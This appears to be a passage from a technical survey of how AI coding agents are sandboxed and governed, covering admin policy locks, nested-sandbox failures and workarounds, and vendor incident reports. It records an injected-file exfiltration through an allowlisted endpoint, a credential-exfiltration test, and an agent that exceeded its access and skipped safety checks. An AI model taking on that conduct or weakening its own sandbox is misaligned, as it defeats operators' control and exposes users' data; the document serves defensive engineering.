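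Codex's `danger-full-access` mode removes both the file and the network limits. A single option, `--yolo` for short, turns off both the sandbox and the approval prompts. OpenAI labels this combination "not recommended", though it suggests full access inside a container that supplies its own isolation. Turning off only the approval prompts leaves Codex's sandbox in place.

Claude Code's bypass mode is nominally less sweeping because it skips approvals but leaves the sandbox on. However, it also lets retries run outside the sandbox and lets commands connect to new hosts, unless an administrator has locked those settings. The sandbox therefore gives much less protection than its presence suggests. A separate setting turns off the file limits but keeps the network limits. A downloaded project can't use that setting, and neither can users once an administrator has imposed file restrictions.

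Administrators can forbid the full-access modes. For Codex, they leave the dangerous options off the list of permitted sandbox modes and approval policies. For Copilot, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes a setting, introduced on 17 June, that prevents Copilot CLI and Visual Studio Code from automatically skipping permission prompts.

### What administrators can lock, and what users can still widen

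Anthropic recommends three settings for companies that want to require the sandbox. One turns the sandbox on, one makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and one stops it from retrying outside the sandbox. For on-or-off settings like these, the administrator's choice overrides the developer's.

When a setting is a list, Claude Code combines the administrator's entries with the developer's, so a developer can add folders that commands may read or write, domains they may contact, and commands that run outside the sandbox. Administrators can lock some of these lists. `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` stops developers from reopening folders for reading, and `allowManagedDomainsOnly` stops them from adding network destinations. Lists of forbidden credentials need no lock, because a developer's additions can only make the policy stricter.

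In October 2026, there was no such lock for the list of folders that commands may write to or the list of commands that skip the sandbox. A developer can therefore still exempt a tool by adding one line to `~/.claude/settings.json`, even if the company imposes all three recommended settings. The administrator could forbid the tool with a deny rule, which users can't override, but then nobody could run it through Claude Code, even inside the sandbox.

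Since version 2.1.285, if an administrator has blocked unsandboxed retries, Claude Code ignores any project file that would loosen the sandbox, including its list of excluded commands. This protects developers who download a malicious project. Anthropic's restrictions are generally tighter against that threat than against the developers themselves.

This choice is defensible because developers already have full access to their own machines, and a tool that blocks their work may lead them to switch to one with weaker safeguards. But an exclusion also gives the agent that access, and an operator who requires the sandbox is usually worried about the agent.

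OpenAI separates Codex's managed settings into requirements, which users can't override, and defaults, which users can change during a session but Codex restores the next time it starts. Requirements can cover the sandbox mode, approval policy, web search, hooks and MCP servers. If a user's choice conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user. If an administrator sets the sandbox mode only as a default, users can still change it during a session.

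Codex is also stricter than Claude Code about exceptions for commands. An administrator's rules can forbid a command or require a prompt for it, but can't grant permission. If an administrator's rule conflicts with a user's, the most restrictive one applies. The administrator still has to anticipate which commands to restrict.

Updates are another difficulty, since a new version may add a mode that an old policy doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Permissions*, as of July 2026, describes newer permission profiles that address this. Once an administrator lists the allowed profiles, Codex denies all others, including any that OpenAI adds later.

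Copilot combines some policies permissively and others strictly. GitHub (2026) announced on 3 August that company-wide settings override team settings unless the administrator lets individual teams change them. If someone belongs to several teams, Copilot applies the least restrictive value that any of those teams has chosen. MCP servers, however, must pass every layer of policy, according to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026), released three days later.

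On 8 September, GitHub (2026) announced that administrators could also centrally manage Copilot's sandbox in JetBrains editors, including its file, network and keychain access. Copilot locks the affected controls in the editor and marks them as managed by the organisation.

### What only device management can enforce

All of these settings depend on the developer running the vendor's program in a place where it reads the company's policy. In its comparison of isolation methods, as of 25 November 2026, Anthropic says that the built-in sandbox is the only one that Claude Code enforces itself. A company can give every team a ready-made container, but Claude Code does not require one, so Anthropic calls using it "a convention rather than an enforcement boundary".

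To stop developers from running the agent outside the container, Anthropic tells companies to use device management software, which controls the settings and programs on staff computers, or a tool that permits only approved software. An operator who wants a boundary around the whole agent process therefore needs to control the machine as well as the agent's settings.

In Codex, an administrator can require hooks that check each command before it runs, but Codex does not deliver the scripts those hooks use. The company has to install them itself through device management.

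Device management also solves a problem with policies sent from a vendor's server: whether they apply may depend on how the user signs in. Codex fetches a company's requirements from OpenAI when someone signs in with a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise account. GitHub also delivered Copilot's managed settings only from its servers at first. On 8 July, GitHub (2026) added delivery through device management and through a file on the machine, and noted that settings delivered in these ways apply however a developer signs in.

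### When a policy does not take effect

A company can set requirements for Codex on OpenAI's server, such as mandatory use of a sandbox, but Codex applies them on what OpenAI calls a "best-effort" basis. It first looks for a valid copy of the policy saved on the machine. If there is none, it tries several times to download the policy, and if that fails, it continues without it, so a sandbox requirement may not be enforced. Companies can reduce this risk by also placing the requirements in a system file or delivering them through device management, because Codex combines all three sources and uses the local ones to fill in whatever the server has not set.

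Mistakes in the file are another cause. On 25 September 2026, GitHub released a validator for Copilot's managed settings. According to the announcement, which Convective quotes, malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". A misplaced comma could leave an administrator believing a rule was in force when Copilot had never applied it. In August, GitHub had described its MCP allowlists as failing closed when a configuration is malformed. The two statements may refer to different errors, such as one bad entry and a file that Copilot can't read at all, but an administrator would have to test to be sure.

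Some valid settings also have no effect in certain places. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* says that not every managed setting applies to every version of Copilot, and advises administrators to check a list of supported programs first. GitHub said in August 2026 that coverage differed between the two environments where Copilot runs cloud sessions. Users can sometimes choose the environment, and some tasks run in only one, so the same request could fall under different rules depending on where someone started it.

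Documentation records what a vendor intended at a given date. It can't show how many operators follow the advice or how often they use an exception, and the intended design can soon change. According to Anthropic's version notes, before version 2.1.285 any settings file, including one in a downloaded project, could redirect sandboxed traffic to a different proxy. Until version 2.1.284, the built-in proxy connected to whatever address an allowed host name resolved to, including addresses on the user's own machine. An operator who read the guide in October but ran a release from the summer would have had weaker protection than the guide described.

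The vendors provide ways to check sandboxes and policy settings. Visual Studio Code has a diagnostic command that shows each policy's current value and where it came from. Codex can run a single command inside its sandbox to show an operator what the sandbox blocks. Convective recommends scripting attempts to read a forbidden folder and contact a blocked domain, then repeating them after every change. For Claude Code, Anthropic advises asking the agent to run the test commands, because commands the user types usually run outside the sandbox.

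## Bug reports and code history: nested sandboxes and fixed paths

Bug reports and the code changes that follow them can show that a conflict exists, which version introduced it and how the vendor responded. They can't show how common the conflict is, because people whose agent starts without trouble don't file reports, and some who do have trouble find a workaround or give up without telling anyone.

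Reporters can also be wrong about causes. In *Linux sandbox*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users of the Antigravity editor describe a sandbox in which every command the agent tries fails, even one that only prints a word. One user, writing in July 2026 from an Ubuntu 24.04 machine, had checked many possible causes. Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces was already off, and the mount that the sandbox seemed to need worked when the user ran it by hand. The user concluded that Antigravity's own sandbox was at fault. A later poster, also on Ubuntu 24.04, suspected the namespace restriction, though the two may have had different faults with the same symptom. The later poster got the agent working by switching it from "Sandboxed" to "Full access", and warned that this removed the sandbox instead of repairing it.

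Codex's history is much better documented, because OpenAI's engineers explain their code changes. The account below runs to April 2026. Some of it will be out of date, since the main events concern version 0.115 and Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 0.169.1 on 18 November. A number with a hash, such as #699, identifies a bug report or code change in a project's own tracker.

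### Why a sandbox fails to start inside another

Suppose an operator runs Codex in a container, and Codex tries to start the project's test runner in its own per-command sandbox. According to *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), OpenAI's developer notes on this sandbox, bubblewrap has to create a user namespace, which gives it the powers to set up the rest. It also has to create a separate view of the running processes and, if the command may not use the network, a separate, empty network.

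Bubblewrap then builds the command's view of the files out of mounts, each of which makes a folder or file system appear at a chosen place. Codex has bubblewrap mount the whole file system read-only, mount the writable folders on top, and cover protected subfolders such as `.git` with more read-only mounts. By default it also mounts a fresh copy of `/proc`, the folder where Linux provides information about running processes, so the command can see only the processes in its own sandbox.

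Each of these steps is a request to the host's kernel, which applies the container's restrictions. Setup can therefore fail at several points:

- Docker's default seccomp filter blocks the system calls that create namespaces, so bubblewrap fails at the first step.
- AppArmor, the system Ubuntu uses to restrict individual programs, can stop bubblewrap partway, while it is setting up user identities or the private network.
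- A container may allow the namespaces but refuse the fresh `/proc`.

These restrictions exist because an ordinary program inside a user namespace can use parts of the kernel that are normally open only to administrators, and a flaw in one of those parts may let the program out of the container. The person who configures the container therefore has good reason to refuse what the agent vendor's sandbox requests, but a stricter container makes that sandbox less likely to start.

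Some designs avoid the conflict. Landlock needs no namespaces, and its policies stack, so a Landlock sandbox can often start in a container that would block bubblewrap. A virtual machine has its own kernel to handle the inner sandbox's requests, which is one attraction of microVMs.

The problem is older than AI agents. The browser engine WebKit also uses bubblewrap on Linux, and its developers wrote code that turns the sandbox off inside Docker. A later change extended this to all container engines. This assumes that any container is an adequate substitute for the sandbox, which may be acceptable for a browser engine. But a container built only to package software may give an agent free access to a mounted home directory.

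### Codex's move from Landlock to bubblewrap

OpenAI decided early on that Codex should not assume by itself that its environment was already locked down. Before change #699, Codex on Linux ran commands without a sandbox even when the user had asked for one. On Windows, it logged a warning and did the same. Sottiaux, an OpenAI engineer, made Codex stop with an error instead, unless the user had set a variable called `CODEX_UNSAFE_ALLOW_NO_SANDBOX`. Users could set it to declare that the environment was already locked down, and OpenAI's own container image for Codex set it by default.

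On 18 December 2025, OpenAI (2025) made this declaration more formal by adding a policy named `external-sandbox` (#8290), for cases where something outside Codex supplies the boundary. Under this policy, Codex puts no limits of its own on files, and a separate field indicates whether the outside environment restricts the network. Other programs can select the policy when they control Codex through its API. The description of the change doesn't mention any check that an outside boundary exists, so Codex apparently relies on the operator's declaration.

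**The Landlock fallback.** At this point, Codex's ordinary Linux sandbox relied on Landlock and seccomp. Its Landlock rules let commands read everything but write only to listed folders, mainly the project folder, so they could not block writes to a subfolder inside the project, such as `.git`. On 14 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) added read-only mounts to protect such subfolders (#9112).

The mounts needed a user namespace, and the sandbox now failed to start on systems that denied one. By that evening viyatb-oai (2026), an OpenAI developer, had written a fix (#9250). When the kernel refuses permission, Codex skips the read-only mounts and continues with Landlock. OpenAI explains in the description that the Landlock protections can still apply without the mounts.

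Partial protection was better than a sandbox that wouldn't start, but the fix also made Codex fail open in part. In a strict container, commands still couldn't write outside the project, but the sandbox no longer protected the subfolders inside it that it normally would. The description doesn't mention a warning to the user, so an operator who had tightened the container could have weakened the inner sandbox without knowing it.

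OpenAI was already preparing a replacement for the default sandbox. It copied bubblewrap's source code into Codex (#10413) and on 4 February added a bubblewrap sandbox that users could switch on (#9938). OpenAI said that bubblewrap offered "a more uniform filesystem isolation model", with read-only folders inside writable ones and finer control of the network. This first version already tried again without `/proc` if the environment did not allow it to be mounted, which shows that the developers expected trouble in containers.

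Another container problem appeared before the switch. Bubblewrap normally creates a user namespace by default, but skips this step when run as root, since root usually has the necessary powers. Root inside a container often lacks them, so when Codex requested the other namespaces without a user namespace, the kernel refused. On 5 March, viyatb-oai made Codex request the user namespace explicitly every time (#13624). This helps root users only in containers that allow user namespaces.

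On 11 March, OpenAI made bubblewrap the default on Linux and kept the old Landlock sandbox as the only override (#13996). The change reached users in version 0.115.

Commands then began to fail on some Ubuntu machines (#14919), even though user namespaces were otherwise available and the system's copy of bubblewrap worked when users tried it. Codex was running a different copy, which OpenAI had bundled with it. Ubuntu's AppArmor profile grants user namespaces to the program at `/usr/bin/bwrap`, so it didn't cover the bundled copy, which was stored elsewhere.

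OpenAI's fix of 17 March made Codex use `/usr/bin/bwrap` whenever it exists (#14963). Otherwise, Codex uses the bundled copy and shows a warning at startup. OpenAI wrote the fix only six days after making bubblewrap the default. But the fix caused trouble on older Linux systems, whose copies of bubblewrap lacked an option that Codex used. OpenAI at first made Codex return to the bundled copy on those systems (#15338). By 6 April, according to OpenAI's *codex-core* (2026), Codex kept the system's copy and ran it without the missing option.

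The same update made Codex test at startup whether it can create the namespaces and warn the user if it can't (#15893). It omits the warning if the user has chosen full access or the `external-sandbox` policy, since neither needs bubblewrap. Six days later, OpenAI made Codex refuse sandboxed commands with a clear message on WSL1, an older way of running Linux programs on Windows that cannot create user namespaces (#17559). Previously, those commands had failed with a raw error from bubblewrap.

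OpenAI's sandbox guide doesn't cover what happens to commands when the sandbox can't start. These reports show that in the spring of 2026 the commands failed. That is safer than Codex's behavior in January, when it quietly dropped part of its protection.

Bubblewrap gave Codex a stronger sandbox on an ordinary computer, and OpenAI says that going back to Landlock weakens it. But bubblewrap also needs more from the kernel, so it is harder to run inside a boundary that an operator has built. Going back to Landlock does not fully solve this problem. OpenAI's *Platform sandboxing details*, which dates from the Landlock period, warned that the sandbox might not work in a container and recommended turning it off there.

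### What each remedy asks the operator to give up

Vendors and users have published several ways to make an agent work when its sandbox can't start in a container. Each one loosens something.

| Remedy | What the operator gives up |
| :- | :- |
| Claude Code's weaker nested mode | Commands can see information about other processes in the container |
| Codex with full access in a container | The separate boundary around commands |
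| Turning off Docker's seccomp filter | The system call filter for everything in the container |
| An AppArmor profile for bubblewrap | Ubuntu's namespace restriction, for one program |
| Turning off the AppArmor restriction | Ubuntu's namespace restriction, for the whole machine |

When a container blocks mounting a new `/proc`, sandboxed commands in Claude Code fail with a bubblewrap error. Anthropic offers a setting for this case, `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`, which makes the container's existing `/proc` visible inside the sandbox. Commands can then read details of processes that a new `/proc` would have hidden. In a container built for one agent, those processes are mostly the agent program and its helpers.

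Anthropic says that the setting "considerably weakens security" and should be used only where something else already enforces isolation. The concession is still relatively small, because the rest of the inner sandbox remains, including its limits on files and the network. The setting seems to solve only the `/proc` problem. Bubblewrap would still need its namespaces, so an operator whose container forbids them would need another solution.

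OpenAI's advice to run Codex with full access inside a container has the advantage of simplicity. The operator controls a single boundary that encloses the commands, the file tools and the MCP servers.

However, this arrangement gives a test script the same access as the agent program, including access to Codex's login. The project's `.git` and `.codex` folders are no longer read-only, and commands can reach the network unless the container blocks it. OpenAI therefore tells people to use the arrangement only with repositories they trust, and to monitor what Codex does. This excludes work on code that nobody has checked, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a container.

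Operators could easily miss that full-access mode also changes the web search default from OpenAI's stored index to live results. An operator who turns off the inner sandbox only because the container replaces it therefore also exposes the model to live web content. A separate setting restores the index or turns search off.

OpenAI's example container partly avoids these losses. Its firewall allows only listed destinations, and it includes bubblewrap so that Codex can keep its own sandbox if the container grants the necessary privileges. An operator who follows the example can therefore have both boundaries, but the outer one has to be more permissive.

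The `external-sandbox` policy skips the inner sandbox and gives commands the same file access as full-access mode, but choosing it declares that an external sandbox is in place. Software that manages many agents could use that declaration to tell whether the inner sandbox was skipped deliberately or carelessly.

The policy helps only if the programs that start Codex pass it on. In issue #223 of codex-plugin-cc, a plugin that lets Claude Code call Codex, a user described an automated code-review pipeline in which Claude Code ran in a Docker container and called Codex for a second opinion. Everything worked except Codex's sandbox, which could not create its namespaces. The user could work around this in an interactive session, but could neither configure nor skip the sandbox in the unattended mode. The user asked for an option to skip it when the host already confines the agent. Codex's own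 code provides for this case, but the plugin gave the user no way to use that provision.

When Cursor starts in a development container, it runs a quick test of its sandbox. If the test fails, Cursor removes the option to run commands in a sandbox from its menu without reporting an error. In *Sandbox mode unavailable in Dev Container unless disabling security options*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user noticed that they lacked the option while colleagues with the same container configuration had it. The user could only choose to approve every command, use a list of allowed commands, or run everything.

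The user found that turning off Docker's seccomp filter brought the option back. Someone replied to confirm the cause and said that turning the filter off was "generally acceptable" for a development container, though it removes more filtering than the sandbox requires. The user then compared the two machines and found that the colleague's container had a feature for running Docker inside Docker. That feature, which had been added for an unrelated reason, weakens the container's security settings enough for Cursor's sandbox to start inside it.

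The user wasn't comfortable with either solution and asked Cursor to publish a minimal seccomp profile, or at least the list of system calls its sandbox needs, for teams in regulated environments. The request is reasonable, since Cursor's developers know which calls the sandbox makes, and an operator with the list could allow those few calls and keep the rest of the filter. Otherwise, each operator has to find them by trial and error and check again after each update.

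**Changing the host's AppArmor rules.** Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend exempting bubblewrap from Ubuntu's user namespace restriction, but Ubuntu's developers planned no profile to exempt it when they introduced the restriction. Their reason, given in the bug report *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions break various applications*, was that bubblewrap can start any program in a new user namespace. According to a comment in another Ubuntu bug report, *AppArmor user namespace creation restrictions cause many applications to crash with SIGTRAP*, exempting bubblewrap would let any application get past the restriction, and a project's own build of bubblewrap would pose the same risk.

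Ubuntu later changed its position. OpenAI says Ubuntu 25.04 includes the bubblewrap profile in its standard AppArmor package, so users of that release should need no extra setup. The objection may also be weaker against a narrow profile. Anthropic says the profile it recommends applies to bubblewrap itself and not to the commands that run inside the sandbox. Even so, the operator is relaxing a rule for the system-wide copy of bubblewrap so that one agent can use it.

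Turning off the restriction altogether removes much more protection, although how much depends on the machine. OpenAI's GitHub Action for Codex, which runs the agent in GitHub's automated workflows, turns it off automatically (#77), but only on Linux machines that GitHub hosts. GitHub discards these machines after the job, so the change doesn't outlast it. Operators who supply their own machines have to arrange the kernel support themselves. If they ran OpenAI's commands on a long-lived server, the restriction would stay off after the job ended.

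OpenClaw is a separate project that runs Codex inside its own Docker sandbox and has to explain the failures to its users. Its documentation recommends an AppArmor profile that covers the OpenClaw service, and presents the machine-wide switch as a fallback for hosts where the loss of protection is acceptable. Its containers have no network by default, and this stricter setting means the operator must let Codex create a network namespace as well as a user namespace.

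OpenClaw can also do without Codex's sandbox. When its own sandbox is active, OpenClaw normally turns off Codex's built-in code mode and the user's MCP servers, which would run on the host, and offers the model shell tools that run inside OpenClaw's container. Users lose some Codex features, but there is no nested sandbox to fail. This works because OpenClaw can replace the tools Codex uses, which an operator with only a container and a firewall can't do.

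### Paths that the code takes for granted

The Ubuntu failure in version 0.115 was partly a file location problem, since the same program worked in one folder and failed in another. OpenAI's first fix made Codex look for bubblewrap at exactly `/usr/bin/bwrap`, but some Linux systems, such as NixOS, keep programs in different folders. Angulo Fabian's update of the NixOS package to Codex 0.118 had to wrap Codex so that it could find bubblewrap.

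By April, Codex was searching the user's `PATH`, the list of folders where the system looks for programs, and using the first copy of bubblewrap it found. This is more flexible than checking a single fixed location. Codex ignores any copy in the current folder. Otherwise, a downloaded project could supply its own "bubblewrap" and Codex would use it to build the sandbox.

Cursor had the reverse problem, in which the sandbox hid one of the vendor's own files. According to *Linux sandbox fails*, a report on Cursor's forum, commands failed in version 2.6.11 because the sandbox could not find ripgrep, a search tool that Cursor installs under `/usr/share/cursor`. The user had already loaded the necessary AppArmor profiles and enabled user namespaces, and reasonably argued that a sandbox should always be able to find its own vendor's program. If Cursor's developers can leave one of their own folders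 out of the sandbox, an operator writing the rules from outside will probably miss some too.

Issue #27786 shows a problem with making OpenCode's settings folder read-only. A user running version 1.15.0 on Arch Linux found that OpenCode installs software packages and the files that track them into `~/.config/opencode` when it starts.

The user complained that thousands of package files make it slow and untidy to keep the configuration folder under version control or copy it between machines, as many people do. Programs that watch the folder for changes can also get stuck reloading. The user asked OpenCode to put the packages in `~/.local/share/opencode` instead.

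Keeping packages in the settings folder makes OpenCode harder to contain, which is a worse problem than untidiness. If an operator makes the folder read-only, OpenCode can't install or update the packages, but if the folder stays writable, the agent can write to both its settings and code it depends on. An operator might get around this by letting OpenCode install its packages once and then locking the folder, though later updates could fail. Moving the packages, as the user proposed, would let operators use the documented division of folders as a boundary.

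**Files that don't exist yet.** A rule about a path can also go wrong when nothing exists at that path. In January, Codex's sandbox stopped with an error if a subfolder it was supposed to protect was missing, and told the user to create it first. By March, according to the developers' notes, Codex instead blocked the missing path with an empty device so that a command couldn't create anything there. But OpenAI's public guide from May says that `.codex` and `.agents` are protected only if they already exist as folders. The guide may be out of date, or it may be describing what holds on every operating system. An operator who wants those folders protected can avoid this uncertainty by creating them in advance.

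Writable folders cause similar trouble. A user of a test version of Codex 0.115 reported that commands failed during setup if the settings listed a writable folder that didn't exist. Anthropic's sandbox runtime ignores such an entry on Linux. Codex's behaviour is more irritating, but the operator finds out that something is wrong.

Claude Code also has to protect settings files that don't exist yet. On Linux it puts an empty, read-only placeholder at the path while a sandboxed command runs, and removes it afterwards. If something kills the session before the cleanup, the placeholder stays. Later sessions treat it as a file to protect, and Claude Code can no longer save the user's settings there, so choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" has no lasting effect.

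Since version 2.1.257, `claude doctor` has warned about leftover placeholders, which the user can delete. The fault errs on the side of safety because it leaves the agent with fewer saved permissions. It still matters to operators who run Claude Code unattended, since automated systems often kill processes that run too long.

Moved folders can also cause problems. Some users keep `~/.claude` in a version-controlled folder elsewhere and leave a link in its place. On a Mac, Claude Code's sandbox follows the link and blocks writes to the real location as well. It also follows `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` when a user has set it. Operators who set their own boundary have to name the real folder themselves.

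*Codex in the Jail* (Hartman, 2026) describes an attempt to run all of Codex inside a Seatbelt profile on a Mac. The profile denied everything by default, then allowed access to one working folder, the temporary folder, the network and several system folders. Codex aborted at startup. The system log showed that macOS had blocked it from reading the top-level folder, `/`, and two system settings.

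Hartman thought that letting Codex read `/` would expose the whole disk, and that a profile loose enough for Codex to start would allow almost everything. Hartman concluded that Seatbelt suits a small program with fixed needs but is too brittle for one that inspects the system as it starts.

That conclusion may be too strong. A Seatbelt rule can cover a folder without covering its contents, so permission to list `/` need not give access to every file on the disk. Anthropic's runtime, which confines all of Claude Code with Seatbelt, is evidence that the general approach can work. But Hartman would probably have run into further refusals, because the published profile allows access to `~/.config/openai`, whereas Codex keeps its settings and login in `~/.codex`. The profile also has no rule for `/usr/bin`, where Codex looks for the macOS command that starts its sandbox.

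On the second attempt, Hartman got Codex working in a container, using Apple's container tool. Hartman gave Codex the current project folder and a dedicated folder that held the login token and preferences and served as the container's home directory. Codex could then write anywhere in that home directory without touching Hartman's real one. The launch command doesn't limit network access, so this setup protects the rest of the Mac's files but would not stop Codex from sending out the project or the token.

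This is one person's experience with one version, and a more patient user might have finished the profile. But it shows that operators lack a maintained list of the system permissions Codex itself needs. OpenAI maintains such a list for the commands Codex runs, and adds it when someone restricts what those commands can read on a Mac, so that common tools keep working. Hartman had to reconstruct the list for Codex from the refusals in the system log.

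## Vendors' accounts of their own containment failures

People who file bug reports usually know only what happened on their own machines. A vendor also has usage data from many customers, private reports from security researchers and results of tests on its own staff, and it knows why its engineers changed a design. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, draws on all of these. It covers three products and describes four risks that the company says it missed.

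Anthropic's engineers wrote the account while they were giving Claude much more access. A year earlier, they would have refused to give it enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but by May such access was routine. Better models and safeguards had made a failure less likely, but wider access had increased the damage a single failure could do.

### Three products, three boundaries

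The chat service claude.ai can write code and run it on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container whose file system lasts for one session. No code runs on the user's computer, so Anthropic mainly has to protect its own systems, and its customers from one another. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and can't reach files on the user's computer.

Claude Code runs on the user's machine. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this reasonable for programmers, who can usually judge a command. But users approved about 93% of the prompts, and within weeks Anthropic saw signs that they were tiring of them. Anthropic then added the per-command sandbox, and the number of prompts fell by 84%.

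The 84% drop in prompts is better evidence of convenience than of safety. Users had been refusing about 7 of every 100 prompts. The sandbox would leave 16 of every 100, and Anthropic doesn't say whether those 16 include the ones users would have refused. The refusal rate and the 84% figure may also come from different groups of users.

Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole instead of checking each step. Anthropic expects such monitoring to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once. Its newer auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions, stops about 83% of actions that go further than the user wanted and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Because the classifier misses some overreaching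 actions, Anthropic recommends using it in addition to a sandbox, not as a replacement.

Claude Cowork is for general office work. Many of its users can't judge a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. The first version ran entirely inside a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. It could access a folder the user had selected and a `.claude` folder, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine in the computer's keychain.

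Cowork's first version ran the whole agent process inside a virtual machine, which Anthropic saw as an advantage over Claude Code. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides which commands to confine, and a misleading instruction or a tired user can get it to run a command unconfined. In Cowork's first version, nothing outside the virtual machine had the authority to make such an exception.

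### What Anthropic missed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three similar flaws in Claude Code. The program processed a project's files before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a malicious project could run commands before the user had agreed. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for consent before it processes a project's settings.

A boundary that the operator sets around the whole agent process would have limited the damage in the meantime, because it is in place before the agent program starts. Claude Code's own sandbox would have helped less, because hooks run outside it.

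**Instructions from a deceived user.** In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code ordinary-looking instructions that included sending out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says a classifier had nothing unusual to detect, because the request really did come from the user. Only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the transfer. This strongly supports outside limits even in a company that trusts its staff, because the employee meant no harm and the model followed instructions.

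Anthropic's Cowork needs a connection to Anthropic's servers to work, so its network allowlist included them. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude send the user's documents to a stranger's Anthropic account at that approved address. Anthropic added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that passes on only requests carrying that machine's own session token. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

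Anthropic concluded that allowing a program to reach a destination means allowing everything the program can do there. Operators who build their own boundary around Claude Code face the same problem, because they normally have to allow `api.anthropic.com` too, and a filter that checks only host names can't tell the operator's account from someone else's. Anthropic was able to base its fix on a token that it issues itself, but an operator would need a proxy that decrypts the traffic and would have to work out which requests the agent program legitimately makes.

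Anthropic wrote the faulty filter itself. The company says that in all three products the widely used components, such as gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software, were dependable, and that the weaknesses were in the code it wrote around them.

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches staff computers for signs of an attack. Anthropic's Cowork runs Claude in a virtual machine that appears to this software as a single process, and the software can't see inside it. When corporate security teams asked why, Anthropic told them that the isolation confining Claude also shut out their monitoring. It offered them event logs to collect afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

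A company whose rules require live monitoring might therefore have to reject Cowork and allow a less confined agent that its software can monitor. An operator who builds a virtual machine can install monitoring software inside it, but Cowork's virtual machine comes ready-made from the vendor.

Anthropic's older help page, *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, said Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of what their staff do with Claude. The newer *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, also from Anthropic, says the Compliance API now includes this activity. EDR software still can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

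### Why the agent loop left the virtual machine

In Cowork's first design, if the virtual machine didn't start, nothing worked, including the part that might have helped the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the *agent loop*, the part of the agent program that queries the model and starts its tools, out of the virtual machine and onto the user's computer. Code that Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails now, Claude can still answer, read files and fetch web pages, but shell commands fail closed, returning an error until the virtual machine recovers.

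Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, and updates to the virtual machine could break the software they depended on. Some had to run outside it anyway because they communicate with other programs on the computer, such as a database. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. On managed computers, administrators can turn them off altogether.

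Anthropic says that moving the agent loop had "minimal security impact", because the virtual machine still controls which files and network destinations Claude's code can reach. That reasoning holds for code, but Claude's file tools and web fetches now run directly on the user's computer, where a permission system in the application checks them against the connected folders and the company's network settings. A flaw in that system could expose files that the virtual machine previously kept out of reach. The system is also custom code, the kind of component that Anthropic says has failed it most often.

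The change also made Cowork less distinct from Claude Code, since a program outside the boundary again decides what some of Claude's tools may do. Anthropic may still have made the right choice, because people who can't get an agent to start will probably look for another one, which may have no virtual machine at all. However, Anthropic doesn't say how often the virtual machine failed, or whether a small diagnostic program outside it would have been enough, so it is hard to judge whether the change was justified.

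By October 2026 the boundary had moved again. Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, though existing desktop installations can still run them locally. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic said users disliked how the local virtual machine took up disk space, drained the battery and reduced performance. They also disliked that work stopped when they closed their laptops.

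| | First version | Local sessions, October 2026 | Cloud sessions, October 2026 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Where does the agent loop run? | In a virtual machine on the user's computer | Directly on the user's computer | In a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Where does Claude's code run? | In the same virtual machine | In a virtual machine on the user's computer | In the same sandbox as the agent loop |
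| How does Claude reach the user's files? | Through folders shared with the virtual machine | Through file tools on the computer, and shared folders for code | Through the desktop app, in folders the user has connected |
| Can the company's EDR software see inside the boundary? | No | No | No |

In the cloud, the agent loop and the code share one sandbox again. A proxy outside the sandbox controls all network traffic, and the sandbox can't reconfigure it. Login tokens for connected services never enter the sandbox. The operator no longer has a machine on which to add its own limits, even though this arrangement looks stricter than the local one. Any local file that Claude opens also goes to Anthropic's servers for processing. Companies have to rely on the settings Anthropic gives them, which include turning cloud sessions off, choosing the network policy and requiring fresh approval for each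 sensitive action.

Anthropic moved the boundary both times for practical reasons, not because of an attack. It first wanted a product that kept working when the virtual machine failed, and later one that used less of the user's computer and could keep running without that computer.

### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in cloud systems and can act on them, for example by restarting a server. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) After a year of running it in production, Microsoft published *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* on 21 August 2026. The engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe four failures in it, none of which involved an attacker:

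- During a test, the agent's GitHub login expired. The agent program was supposed to supply a new one, but the agent started the login procedure itself, got a researcher to complete it and saved the result.
- Asked to interpret a screenshot, the agent sent the test image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- The agent came across a customer's credential in a code repository. It repeated the credential in its report and stored it in memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
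- The agent was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. A logging service failed after the third, and the agent went ahead because the case resembled an earlier one.

Mehta and Agarwal trace the first two failures to how Microsoft had arranged the system. The agent program, its tools, its credentials and the code the model wrote were all on one machine, a layout they say came from coding assistants. That layout works better when a person is watching. In an agent that works alone, the model's code could read the agent program's source and use the machine's network connection.

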